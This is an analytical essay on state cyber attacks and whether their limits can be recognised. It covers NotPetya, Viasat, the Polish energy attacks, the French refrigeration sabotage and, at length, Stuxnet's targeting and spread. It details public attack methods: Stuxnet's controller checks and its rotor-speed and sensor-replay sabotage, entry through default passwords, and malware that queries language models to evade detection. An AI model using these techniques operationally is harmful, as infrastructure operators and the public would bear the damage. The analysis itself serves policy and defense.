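An attacker with other access, like the one with implants in ten power stations, could list that access and withdraw. The target could check every entry on the list, but not whether the list was complete. The attacker would also lose more than the access it listed, because the target's investigators could learn its methods and look for them in other networks. An attacker that broke into only one system has no other access to give up, so it can't make this gesture.

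The target has reason to plan for the worst. Mandiant warns that companies that cannot determine the scope of an intrusion may have to assume and disclose a worst-case theft. An AI company might also have to consider whether the intruder had tampered with its models. A government that reasons the same way will respond to the largest intrusion that fits the evidence, which may be much larger than the real one.

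### Is better monitoring closing the gap?

Some evidence suggests that defenders are catching up. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. Early detection gives an intruder less time to build other ways in. T-Mobile did better against Salt Typhoon than many of its competitors. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company's security staff searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, found a compromised system early in the intrusion and physically cut its cable at a data center in Washington state.

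AI could help defenders most with stolen passwords, because software can compare far more logins than human analysts can and pick out the unusual ones. Mandiant reports that security teams already use AI to do more with the staff they have, but doesn't measure the effect. Its data end in December 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so the figures may understate what defenders can now do. Attackers benefit too, as Mandiant has seen malware that queries language models during an operation to evade detection.

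Faster analysis can't recover logs that nobody kept, and it won't help much on a device that produces none. Organizations can partly fix this by storing logs for years and immediately copying them to a separate machine before an intruder can erase them. In the example with three implants, raising the chance of finding each from 60 to 90 percent would raise the chance of finding all three from 22 to about 73 percent. A target that had watched a small, important network this closely might well recognize that an attack had stopped there. Doing the same for a country's power grid or telephone system would be much harder. The attacker would also need to know how good the target's monitoring was before relying on it to show that an attack was limited, and governments have good reasons to keep that secret.

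## Can the effects of a cyber attack be kept to the intended target?

An attacker may intend to disable one system and still harm many others. Spillover is harm to systems or countries other than the intended target. It can obscure limited intent because governments react to the damage they suffer, and an attack that does more damage than planned can look like one meant to be large. According to the National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*, the indirect effects of a cyber attack usually matter more than the direct ones, while the reverse is usually true of bombs and missiles.

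The effects of a cyber attack can spread beyond the target in three ways. Malicious code can copy itself onto machines the attacker didn't choose. The attacker can disable a service that the target shares with others. The failure of a system can also harm the people and equipment that depend on it. This wider harm may be accidental, but an attacker may also want it or not care about it.

### NotPetya and code that spreads by itself

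On June 27, 2017, a program later named NotPetya began destroying data on computers across Ukraine. Its makers had broken into a Kyiv software company and hidden a backdoor in updates to M.E.Doc, the company's accounting program, which many businesses used to file Ukrainian taxes. A foreign company with an office in Ukraine was likely to have M.E.Doc on at least one computer.

NotPetya could spread from that computer in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows using EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA had developed and an unknown group had leaked that April. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but NotPetya also collected passwords from each infected machine's memory and used them to log in to other machines, including patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, though analysts found within days that victims could not get their files back by paying.

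NotPetya spread mostly inside private networks rather than across the open internet, so it left Ukraine largely through the networks of international companies. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck, FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express, the food company Mondelez and the French building-materials maker Saint-Gobain. It also reached Russia, where the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks. Rosneft said it kept producing oil by switching to a backup control system.

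The usual damage figure of $10 billion is a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Andy Greenberg of *Wired* in 2018. The losses Greenberg listed for six large companies add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest is an estimate of harm spread over many other victims.

The British and US governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over that attack and others. Security companies call their unit Sandworm. Russia denied responsibility.

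The White House described NotPetya as part of a Russian effort to destabilize Ukraine, which would mean the foreign losses were spillover. But Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, told Greenberg that the attack was a warning to foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine. The damage at Russia's Rosneft is evidence against careful planning, but it is also consistent with an attacker willing to harm some Russian firms to reach everyone else.

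The attackers could have been more selective. The security firm ESET found that the M.E.Doc backdoor collected the registration number of each Ukrainian company it reached, so the attackers could tell whose network they were in. But they released a program that destroyed data without checking where it was running. Even if they meant to harm only Ukraine, a victim could not have learned that from the program.

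### Viasat and a shared network

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network without needing code that spreads by itself. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how they got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect, although a factory reset would restore them.

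Modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Within five weeks, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

The attack on Viasat's network stayed within one consumer section and did not affect the government customers whom Viasat managed directly on the same satellite. But that section was a commercial division that extended beyond Ukraine, so most of the affected customers were in countries that were not at war.

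The Record reports that the attack also affected 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept generating electricity on automatic control, but engineers could no longer monitor or operate them remotely without the satellite link. To foresee this, the attackers would have had to know both who Viasat's customers were and what they used their modems for.

Britain, the United States and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia on May 10, 2022, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research center. Russia has repeatedly denied conducting offensive cyber operations. US and EU officials believed the attack was meant to stop Ukraine's government and military from communicating, which suggests that the disruption to the German turbines was incidental. But an attacker who can choose which modems receive a command can also leave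 some out. Perhaps the attackers could not tell which modems were in Ukraine, did not think sorting them was worth the time, or welcomed the disruption elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the attack achieved much. The security researcher who writes as j91321 (2026) notes in *December pattern in Eastern European cyber effect operations* that analysts dispute its military effect, since Russian jamming could account for most of the disruption.

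### Poland's energy sector

The effects of the 2025 cyber attacks in Poland stayed small, but perhaps not because the attackers wanted them to. On December 29, during snowstorms and low temperatures, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber emergency teams, calls the attacks "purely destructive" and compares them to arson.

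At the wind and solar farms, the attackers used default passwords to get into the controllers through which grid operators supervise each site, and corrupted or erased them. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat plant, where intruders had stolen data for months, the attackers launched a program to destroy files. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, but that failed too.

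CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a second heat plant, serving about 50,000 people, through a route that CERT Polska had not seen before. At one of the hacked wind farms, the attackers took over a mobile router connected to a private network that the grid operator ran for communicating with its equipment. They searched that network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. After exploring the plant for a week, they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored both before any customer lost heat.

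The attackers therefore got from a wind farm to an unrelated plant through the shared network. They studied the plant before they struck it, so this was not spillover, unlike the effect on the German turbines, which may have been. But they may not have known they could reach the plant until they searched the network, in which case they could hardly have set the attack's limits in advance.

The harm stayed small partly because of security software, quick repairs and the way the grid works. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the grid. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that a senior minister nevertheless said the country had come "very close" to a blackout. The two statements may be compatible, because CERT Polska's calculation left out the heat plants.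 Still, an attacker would have gained little by carefully choosing a harmless number of wind farms if Poland's leaders had judged the attack by what it might have done.

Heat supply also shows why the harm from physical dependence is so hard to limit. If the attackers had stopped the larger plant, they could have chosen when the failure began, but the harm would have depended on the weather and on how long engineers took to restart it.

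Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. The security firms ESET and Dragos named Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya. CERT Polska instead found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. WTOP notes that the FBI associates this group with Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The file-destroying program shared some features with Sandworm's tools, but too few for CERT Polska to say whether Sandworm took part.

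In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Center 16, and the Polish government welcomed the EU's announcement in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). The Kremlin has repeatedly denied such operations.

The disagreement matters for judging intent because Sandworm has a long record of sabotage, whereas no one had publicly tied the FSB group to a destructive attack before. If the FSB group was responsible, governments that had treated its earlier intrusions as spying have reason to reexamine them. The attack also may not have been meant as a message to Poland. j91321 points out that a major attack linked to Russia has hit Eastern Europe every December since 2023, and suggests that Russian agencies may want results to show their superiors before the year ends. This is only a hypothesis.

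### The French refrigerators

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. Commercial freezers periodically warm their coils to melt ice, and the attackers set the defrosting temperatures far too high. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a joint report by French cyber and intelligence agencies, records large losses of goods and at least 15 fires. Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) reports more than 700 affected sites and tens of millions of euros in damage.

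The victims included most of the large supermarket chains, but also small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives. The attackers also interfered with equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. This mixture suggests they chose targets by the type of equipment they could reach rather than by company. CERT-FR found that they had used FOFA, a search tool that lists internet-connected devices.

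France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. CERT-FR bases this on four main pieces of evidence:

- The attackers used the same servers to scan industrial equipment, with techniques that the unit had used since at least April.
- The unit regularly uses FOFA.
- A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicized the attack on October 13.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

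Another group could use FOFA or plant Farsi text, so the servers and scanning techniques are probably the best evidence. France summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased" (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France*).

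If the purpose was sabotage and destabilization, as France says, the spoiled food was the point of the attack and not spillover. It is less clear whether the attackers intended the fires, because evidence that someone raised a temperature setting doesn't show whether they wanted a fire. Fires broke out at roughly 2 percent of the sites, so the attackers may have wanted only to spoil food and overlooked the danger, or they may have hoped for fires and mostly failed. The unit had claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April, so if France is right about who did it, the attackers had some chance to learn what such tampering can do. Whether or not they wanted fires, they could not have known which stores would burn or who would be inside.

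Early in November, similar attacks struck more than 100 stores in at least 10 other European countries. Newsweek reports that it remains unclear whether the same hackers were responsible. If they were not, imitators had spread the harm beyond the first attackers' control. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025) treats the reuse of an attacker's technology as a separate source of harm to civilians. NotPetya's use of a leaked NSA tool is an example of such reuse.

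### The case that cyber attacks can be precise

These cases do not prove that cyber attacks are bound to spread. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, who work on computer security and policy, argued in an article written before NotPetya that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. They set two technical conditions for a cyber weapon that can discriminate:

1. The attacker must be able to direct it at explicitly chosen targets.
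2. When the attacker does so, it must minimize significant harm to everything else.

To meet the first condition, the attacker needs detailed intelligence about the target, and code that acts alone also has to check where it is before doing damage. It can look for a particular model of controller, a particular arrangement of equipment or, best of all, known serial numbers. Some invented figures show how much such checks can achieve. Suppose code reaches 100,000 machines by accident and one in 10,000 happens to match the description of the target. Then:

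expected wrong hits = 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

If the code makes a second, independent check that only one machine in 1,000 would pass by chance, the expected number falls to 0.01. The code must also spread without clogging the networks it passes through, because clogging them would do harm even if the code never damaged a file.

The second condition is harder to meet because it concerns machines that the attacker never touches. Bellovin, Landau and Lin give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server that the health ministry also uses. An attacker who studied only the foreign ministry could hit the intended machine and still cut off the health ministry's mail. They add that damaging a system can be more harmful to connected computers than destroying it. Those computers may be programmed to handle a lost connection but not to detect false or delayed data, so they keep running and produce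 errors.

They support their case with four attacks: the floods of traffic that overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008, Stuxnet, and North Korea's attack on Sony in 2014. They argue that none did significant damage beyond its target. The attackers at Sony explored the network for months and chose what to destroy. Stuxnet infected computers in several countries but caused destruction only at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

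Four successes prove that precise attacks are possible, but they don't establish that precision is usual. Stuxnet's attackers also had a reason to be precise, because damage elsewhere could have exposed an operation that needed to stay secret. An attacker who wants to cause public fear or plans to strike only once has less reason to be careful.

Acton points out in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* that guided bombs and cruise missiles tend to cause much less collateral damage than the unguided weapons before them. Cyber attacks could become more precise in the same way, so their early record may be a poor guide to what careful attackers could do. But precise guidance doesn't help if planners choose the wrong target. In 1999 American guided bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Cyber attackers are more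 exposed to such errors because a precise cyber attack usually requires more intelligence than a precise air strike. A map may show planners that a hospital is next to a target, but they need other intelligence to learn that it depends on the target's server.

An attacker can also limit how long an attack's effects last. In a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), Schmidle, Sulmeyer and Buchanan compare cyber weapons with nonlethal ones such as tear gas. They note that an attacker can stop a flood of traffic at will or decrypt files that it has locked. The target can repair other damage, such as some erased disks, with time and effort. The damage to the KA-SAT modems was of this kind, but some sabotage is very hard to undo. Schmidle, Sulmeyer and Buchanan conclude that a cyber attack could be narrow enough to avoid nearly all collateral damage, but describe this as partly an aspiration.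 Reversing an attack also may not undo its consequences, since restoring a freezer's settings does not bring back spoiled food or put out a fire.

### Which attacks can be bounded, and can the target tell?

An attack is most likely to stay contained when few others use or depend on the target system, and when people direct each step and can reverse the effect. Attacks on shared services are riskier, but the attacker can limit the direct effects by choosing exactly which customers to disconnect. The indirect effects depend on what those customers were using the service for. Code that spreads by itself can be safe if it reliably identifies its target, but is otherwise the most dangerous. Attacks on heating, refrigeration and similar equipment are hard to contain even when the attacker hits exactly the right machines, because the harm continues outside the computers.

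The target will usually learn about these limits too late to shape its first response. At the second Polish heat plant, staff first blamed a contractor's mistake, and the investigation took more than three months. France took four weeks to name an attacker publicly. In the first hours of the KA-SAT attack, Viasat could see modems disappearing, but it could not know whether the attackers would go on to attack the rest of the network.

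Engineers can sometimes tell sooner whether an attack is limited if its code spreads by itself, because they can look for a limit in the code. They soon found that NotPetya had none. When people direct an attack by hand, the limit depends only on their decisions, and they could send the same command to another thousand modems an hour later.

Observers may be unable to see a limit even when it is written into an attack's code. Bellovin, Landau and Lin recommend encrypting the destructive part of a weapon with a key derived from the target machine, so that nobody else can reuse it. They cite Gauss, a spying program that used this method. The security firm Kaspersky, which discovered Gauss in 2012, could not decrypt its encrypted part and asked the public for help. Encrypting code this way makes spillover less likely, but it also prevents anyone without the right machine from reading the code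 and confirming that the attack is limited.

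## How narrowly was Stuxnet aimed, and how did Iran read it?

Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the best available test of whether a target can recognize a limit written into code. Its makers restricted what it would damage, and outside engineers later found and published many of those restrictions. But the operation was nearly over by the time Iran could read about them.

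According to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), the United States and Israel built Stuxnet under the code name Olympic Games. This account relies largely on reporting by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter. Neither government has officially admitted building it.

### How the code found and strained the centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. At Natanz, Iran linked IR-1 centrifuges, an old and fragile model, in groups of 164 called cascades.

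The earliest known version of Stuxnet was in development as early as 2005 and in circulation by November 2007, according to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how this version took over the controllers that ran the plant's protection system, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, thinks the attackers meant to stop each time before the gas turned solid. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and given Iranian engineers an obvious cause to find.

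In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the speed of the rotors. Before doing so, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 study by the security company Symantec, the code checked for a particular Siemens controller with a particular network card. The controller had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set a motor's speed) from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The code then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second).

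If everything matched, the code commanded the motors to speed up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow to 2 hertz and return to 1,064, which took 50 minutes. It then repeated the cycle.

These numbers fit the IR-1 closely. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 meters per second at 1,410 hertz. The aluminum fails at about 440 to 450 meters per second. They doubted that 15 minutes was long enough for the rotor to reach full speed, but the attack did not depend on reaching it. Langner points out that a rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, so each slowdown and restart is another chance for it to crack.

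Langner says only the valve attack used recordings, although many accounts, including Aanonsen's, describe operators watching old recordings while the centrifuges broke. During the speed attack, the code suspended the plant's control program, so any display that relied on that program would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so nobody would have found this odd. Langner thinks workers in the hall could have heard the machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

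The attackers restricted the 2009 and 2010 versions in other ways too:

- The code would not infect a computer after June 24, 2012.
- A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection.
- The code spread through local networks, USB sticks and Siemens project files, but never to random internet addresses.
- The speed attack left the plant's protection system running, so the system could still isolate damaged centrifuges.

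Stuxnet's expiry date was a weaker limit than it sounds. Langner found nothing in the code that could remove it from a controller it had already altered, so the date would have stopped new infections but probably not sabotage already under way. He also rejects the idea that the attackers could have called off the operation. They could have stopped sending new versions, but after Iran's telecommunications provider blocked their control servers in August 2010, the code ran on its own.

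### How it reached 155 countries

The first version spread only through Siemens project files, so somebody had to get an infected file or laptop to the plant. Langner suspects that the attackers made the 2009 version copy itself because they had lost that route. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran.

In Langner's reconstruction, contractors spread Stuxnet beyond Natanz. An engineer who worked there would take an infected laptop to another client, such as a cement plant, where other contractors' laptops would pick up the code. Some of those companies had remote connections to offices abroad. Langner says an infected controller could not have passed Stuxnet to an engineer's laptop, because it held only the sabotage code and not the part that spread. He therefore rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet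 escape from Natanz that way.

By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent were in Iran, leaving roughly 40,000 elsewhere. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only machines that could reach the attackers' servers, and Iranian machines stopped appearing in the data once Iran blocked connections to those servers.

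The code did not sabotage equipment on those other machines unless it found the right controllers, so their owners mostly had to remove the infection. Each infected computer that could go online sent the attackers its name and address, and Langner concludes that they expected Stuxnet to reach uninvolved computers and accepted this. An attack can therefore enter many computers even if it damages only a few targets. The spread also helped to end the operation, because the newer version's elaborate methods of spreading caught the attention of VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, in June 2010.

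### How much damage it did

Iran has never published its losses, so estimates start from centrifuge counts by inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security inferred from these counts that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 12 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Inspectors also found 11 cascades disconnected in one part of the plant. Those held 1,804 centrifuges, or 21 percent of the peak, but they were not necessarily broken.

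IR-1s broke often even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year, which for a three-month period gives

8,692 × 0.10 ÷ 4, or about 217 failures.

If Iran lost the 1,000 centrifuges within about three months, its loss rate was four to five times the worst normal rate. This was clearly unusual, but a badly made batch could have caused it instead of Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the two brands of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for, and they called Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation. Aanonsen's figure of more than a thousand destroyed centrifuges rests partly on their estimate, so it is not independent confirmation.

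Estimates of the delay differ more. Langner puts it at two years. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) reports that Stuxnet is widely credited with slowing Iran's progress toward a bomb. In a draft quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), Albright's institute judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. A Cato Institute analysis suggests that the attacks spurred Iran to produce more enriched uranium. Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms, and its stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

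These estimates partly measure different things. Iran could make more uranium each month and still have fewer working centrifuges than it had planned. Measuring the delay would also require knowing how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet, which nobody knows. The stockpile figures rule out a crippling blow, but not a delay of a year or two in reaching a larger capacity.

Langner argues that the attackers never wanted to cripple Iran's nuclear program. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, so he estimates that destroying every running machine at once would have delayed the program by no more than two years, the same delay he attributes to Stuxnet. He describes Stuxnet as a "low-yield weapon" meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

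### What Iran could tell while Stuxnet was working

This design depended on Iran not knowing it was under attack. Centrifuges had been failing at Natanz from the start, and the control room screens marked failed ones with gray dots. Iran was so used to these failures that it released press photographs from 2008 with the dots visible, so a few more dots did not suggest sabotage. According to Aanonsen, the plant's managers were convinced that human error was to blame, and officials reportedly dismissed some of the scientists.

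Iran had some reason to suspect sabotage. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish frequency converters at the pilot plant at Natanz. But a government that suspects sabotage and can't tell it from faulty parts can't learn how much sabotage the attacker intends. Iran noticed the breakages but didn't recognize them as an attack, so the operation conveyed neither a limit nor a threat while it was working.

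*Understanding Cyber Conflict* groups Stuxnet with Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as examples of preventive force. The two operations had similar aims, but Iraq could see at once what it had lost, and Israel soon claimed responsibility.

### What Iran learned after the exposure

Once researchers had copies of the code, Iran could in principle learn what limits it contained, and foreign companies provided much of the analysis for free. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and followed the outside findings. By mid-November, five months after VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet, Albright's institute was publicly asking whether Iran's centrifuges were the target.

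Iranian officials played the attack down. On November 23 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that Iran had stopped it before it did any harm. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him, admitting problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Neither statement shows how Iran's leaders understood the aims behind Stuxnet. They may have thought the damage was slight, or they may have played it down to hide a weakness and avoid public pressure to retaliate. They were also viewing the code alongside other attacks. On the day Ahmadinejad spoke, attackers in Tehran killed one Iranian nuclear scientist with a bomb and wounded another, and he blamed Israel and Western governments.

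The code was mixed evidence of limited intent. An engineer could see that the speed attack would run only on equipment much like that at Natanz. But the 2010 version still contained the older valve attack, which was switched off but could have done far more damage. Langner adds that the data Stuxnet sent back to the attackers could have exposed the contractors' other clients and perhaps secret nuclear sites. Iranians who examined the code could have concluded that the attackers had held back, or that they were looking for their next target.

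Later discoveries suggest that Stuxnet was part of a longer campaign. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, the security company SentinelOne found that attackers used a program called Fast16 in 2005 to falsify the results of high-precision calculations. SentinelOne has evidence that the United States may have built it. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the probable target was Iran, and that the program made engineers think tests had gone badly when they may have gone well. If so, Iran could have understood Stuxnet's limits perfectly and still not have learned the limits of the campaign from it.

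### Were the attacks on Aramco and US banks a reply?

Several scholars cited by Aanonsen say Iran's security services made cyber defense and attack a priority after Stuxnet. In March 2012 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered the creation of a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. Iran also had other reasons for such measures. Protesters had organized online after its disputed election in 2009, and the council also oversees internet censorship.

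In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco. Floods of traffic disrupted the websites of American banks, sporadically from December 2011 and almost every week from September 2012. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks and said the seven had worked for companies acting on behalf of Iran's government. Iran denied responsibility for both operations.

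A Cato Institute commentary states flatly that Stuxnet motivated the attacks on both the banks and Aramco. The evidence is better for the banks. In an April 2013 memo for the NSA's director, agency analysts wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks to be retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew of the attacks. The Intercept published the memo in 2015. This is one side's intelligence assessment, but it rests on more than timing. The analysts did not single out Stuxnet, and "Western activities" could also cover other sabotage or sanctions.

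The analysts gave no such motive for the Aramco attack. They noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012 and that Iran had shown a clear ability to learn from what others did. This suggests that Iran copied that more recent attack on the same industry rather than Stuxnet. The choice of targets also fits other grievances, since in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the international banking network SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks.

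The groups that claimed the attacks did not mention Stuxnet. One cited Saudi policy in countries such as Syria and Bahrain, and the other an American-made video insulting Islam. If these were cover stories, Iran was disguising its reply to an attack that had itself been disguised, and Washington had to intercept Iranian communications to learn what Iran was replying to. According to the memo, Washington had no indication that Iran planned to erase data at an American or British target, but could not rule it out. It therefore had no clear idea how far Iran would go.

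### Nitro Zeus

In February 2016 the *New York Times* and Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* disclosed a much larger American plan, called Nitro Zeus. The United States had prepared to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy over the nuclear program failed and war followed. According to the *Times*, the preparations involved thousands of people and included placing implants in Iranian networks. The government shelved the plan after the nuclear agreement of 2015.

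Nitro Zeus was a plan for a war that the U.S. government was trying to avoid, and armed forces routinely prepare for wars they don't want, so the plan does not prove that the United States meant to go further than Stuxnet. But an Iranian official who looked at Stuxnet in 2010 and guessed that the Americans were also preparing to shut down Iran's electricity would have been largely right. If the official had then found one of the implants, nothing in it would have shown that the United States intended to use it only in a war.

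A target's suspicion of wider preparation can therefore be reasonable. The United States could have wanted Stuxnet only to slow Iran's nuclear program and still have held access that would let it do far worse, and Iran had reason to care about both the aim and the access.

### Restraint or a license to retaliate?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in a 2013 article, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, that the case undermines claims of a revolution in warfare. He repeated the argument a year later in an exchange with Lucas Kello, who thought scholars were neglecting a serious new danger (Lindsay and Kello, in *A Cyber Disagreement*). Lindsay stressed how much the operation required for a modest result. It took years of planning and reconnaissance, and the Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, on top of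 what the intelligence agencies had already spent building their skills. Yet Stuxnet only made enrichment less efficient, although Iran had not even changed default passwords.

Lindsay attributes the attackers' restraint to fear of discovery. Stuxnet could work only if it stayed secret, so its makers had to keep the damage low enough to pass for ordinary breakdowns. This explanation is persuasive, and Langner's engineering evidence supports it, at least for the valve attack. (Langner thinks the attackers cared less about discovery by 2009.) But it also makes the restraint a poor signal of limited intent, because an attacker who planned to ruin Iran's whole economy later would have had the same reason to limit the damage at Natanz. Iran could infer from the limited damage that the attackers wanted to stay hidden, but not what else they wanted.

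In December 2010 Albright and colleagues warned that Stuxnet might lead hostile states to feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified version of the code, and that such an attack could shut down large parts of a power grid. Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, was less worried, pointing out that armed forces had been using cyber attacks since the 1990s.

The attacks of 2012 only partly support the warning. Iran seems to have retaliated against American banks for something the West did to its nuclear program, and Stuxnet is an obvious candidate. But neither Shamoon nor the floods of traffic against the banks used Stuxnet's code, and neither affected a power grid. Iran also denied both attacks, so it never publicly claimed that Stuxnet justified them.

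Iran did not answer Stuxnet with armed force either. Its leaders may have recognized a limited attack and chosen a limited reply, or they may have feared what the United States would do to them in a war. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz in June 2025, but this is weak evidence of what Stuxnet's makers intended. It came 15 years later and under a different US president, although Benjamin Netanyahu was Israel's prime minister in both 2010 and 2025. The bombing does show that Iran would have been unwise to take the limits in the code as a promise of future restraint.

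## Can choosing a cyber operation over a bomb show restraint?

Iran could learn little from Stuxnet's code about what else the attackers had planned. But it could see that they had sabotaged Natanz instead of bombing it the way Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The best argument that cyber operations convey limited intent relies on this kind of comparison between what an attacker did and what it could have done.

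Erica Lonergan and her co-author Shawn Lonergan made that case in a 2022 article, *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises*, and in a book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). An accommodative signal mixes resolve with reassurance. The sender hits back, so its leaders can tell their public that they have done something, but it holds back enough to give both sides room to calm down. The theory has three premises:

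1. Cyber operations usually do modest damage, which the target can often repair.
2. Secrecy lets both governments avoid a public test of will.
3. A state that uses a cyber operation when it could have used force shows that it does not want to escalate.

The same traits make cyber operations poor threats. In a 2021 Good Authority article, Lonergan (writing as Erica Borghard) and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argued that cyber operations mostly fail as signals. They are hard to notice and attribute, most require too little sacrifice to show resolve, and the target may discover them at the wrong time. Their example was a reported Chinese intrusion into India's power grid during a border confrontation. If China meant it as a warning, it seems to have reached India too late to matter.

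A weak weapon undermines a threat, which has to convince the target that the sender can and will do great harm. But it suits reassurance, because the sender then wants the target to believe it will settle for less harm than it could do. By choosing a cyber operation, the sender gives up the damage a bomb would have done, and its leaders may look soft at home. A state that wanted a wider war would be less willing to accept those drawbacks. As with a threat, the target still has to notice the operation and know who carried it out.

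### Do small effects show small aims?

The Lonergans say the damage is modest partly because attacks on important targets take long preparation and may still fail. The attacker can also lose a source of intelligence by attacking, so a state may prefer to keep spying.

NotPetya is a hard case for this premise because it did so much damage. Even so, seven allied governments took until the following February to blame Russia, and the only visible penalty was sanctions on a limited number of people, which were also a response to other Russian hacking. The Lonergans acknowledge that there may also have been secret retaliation, but any such retaliation set off no visible escalation.

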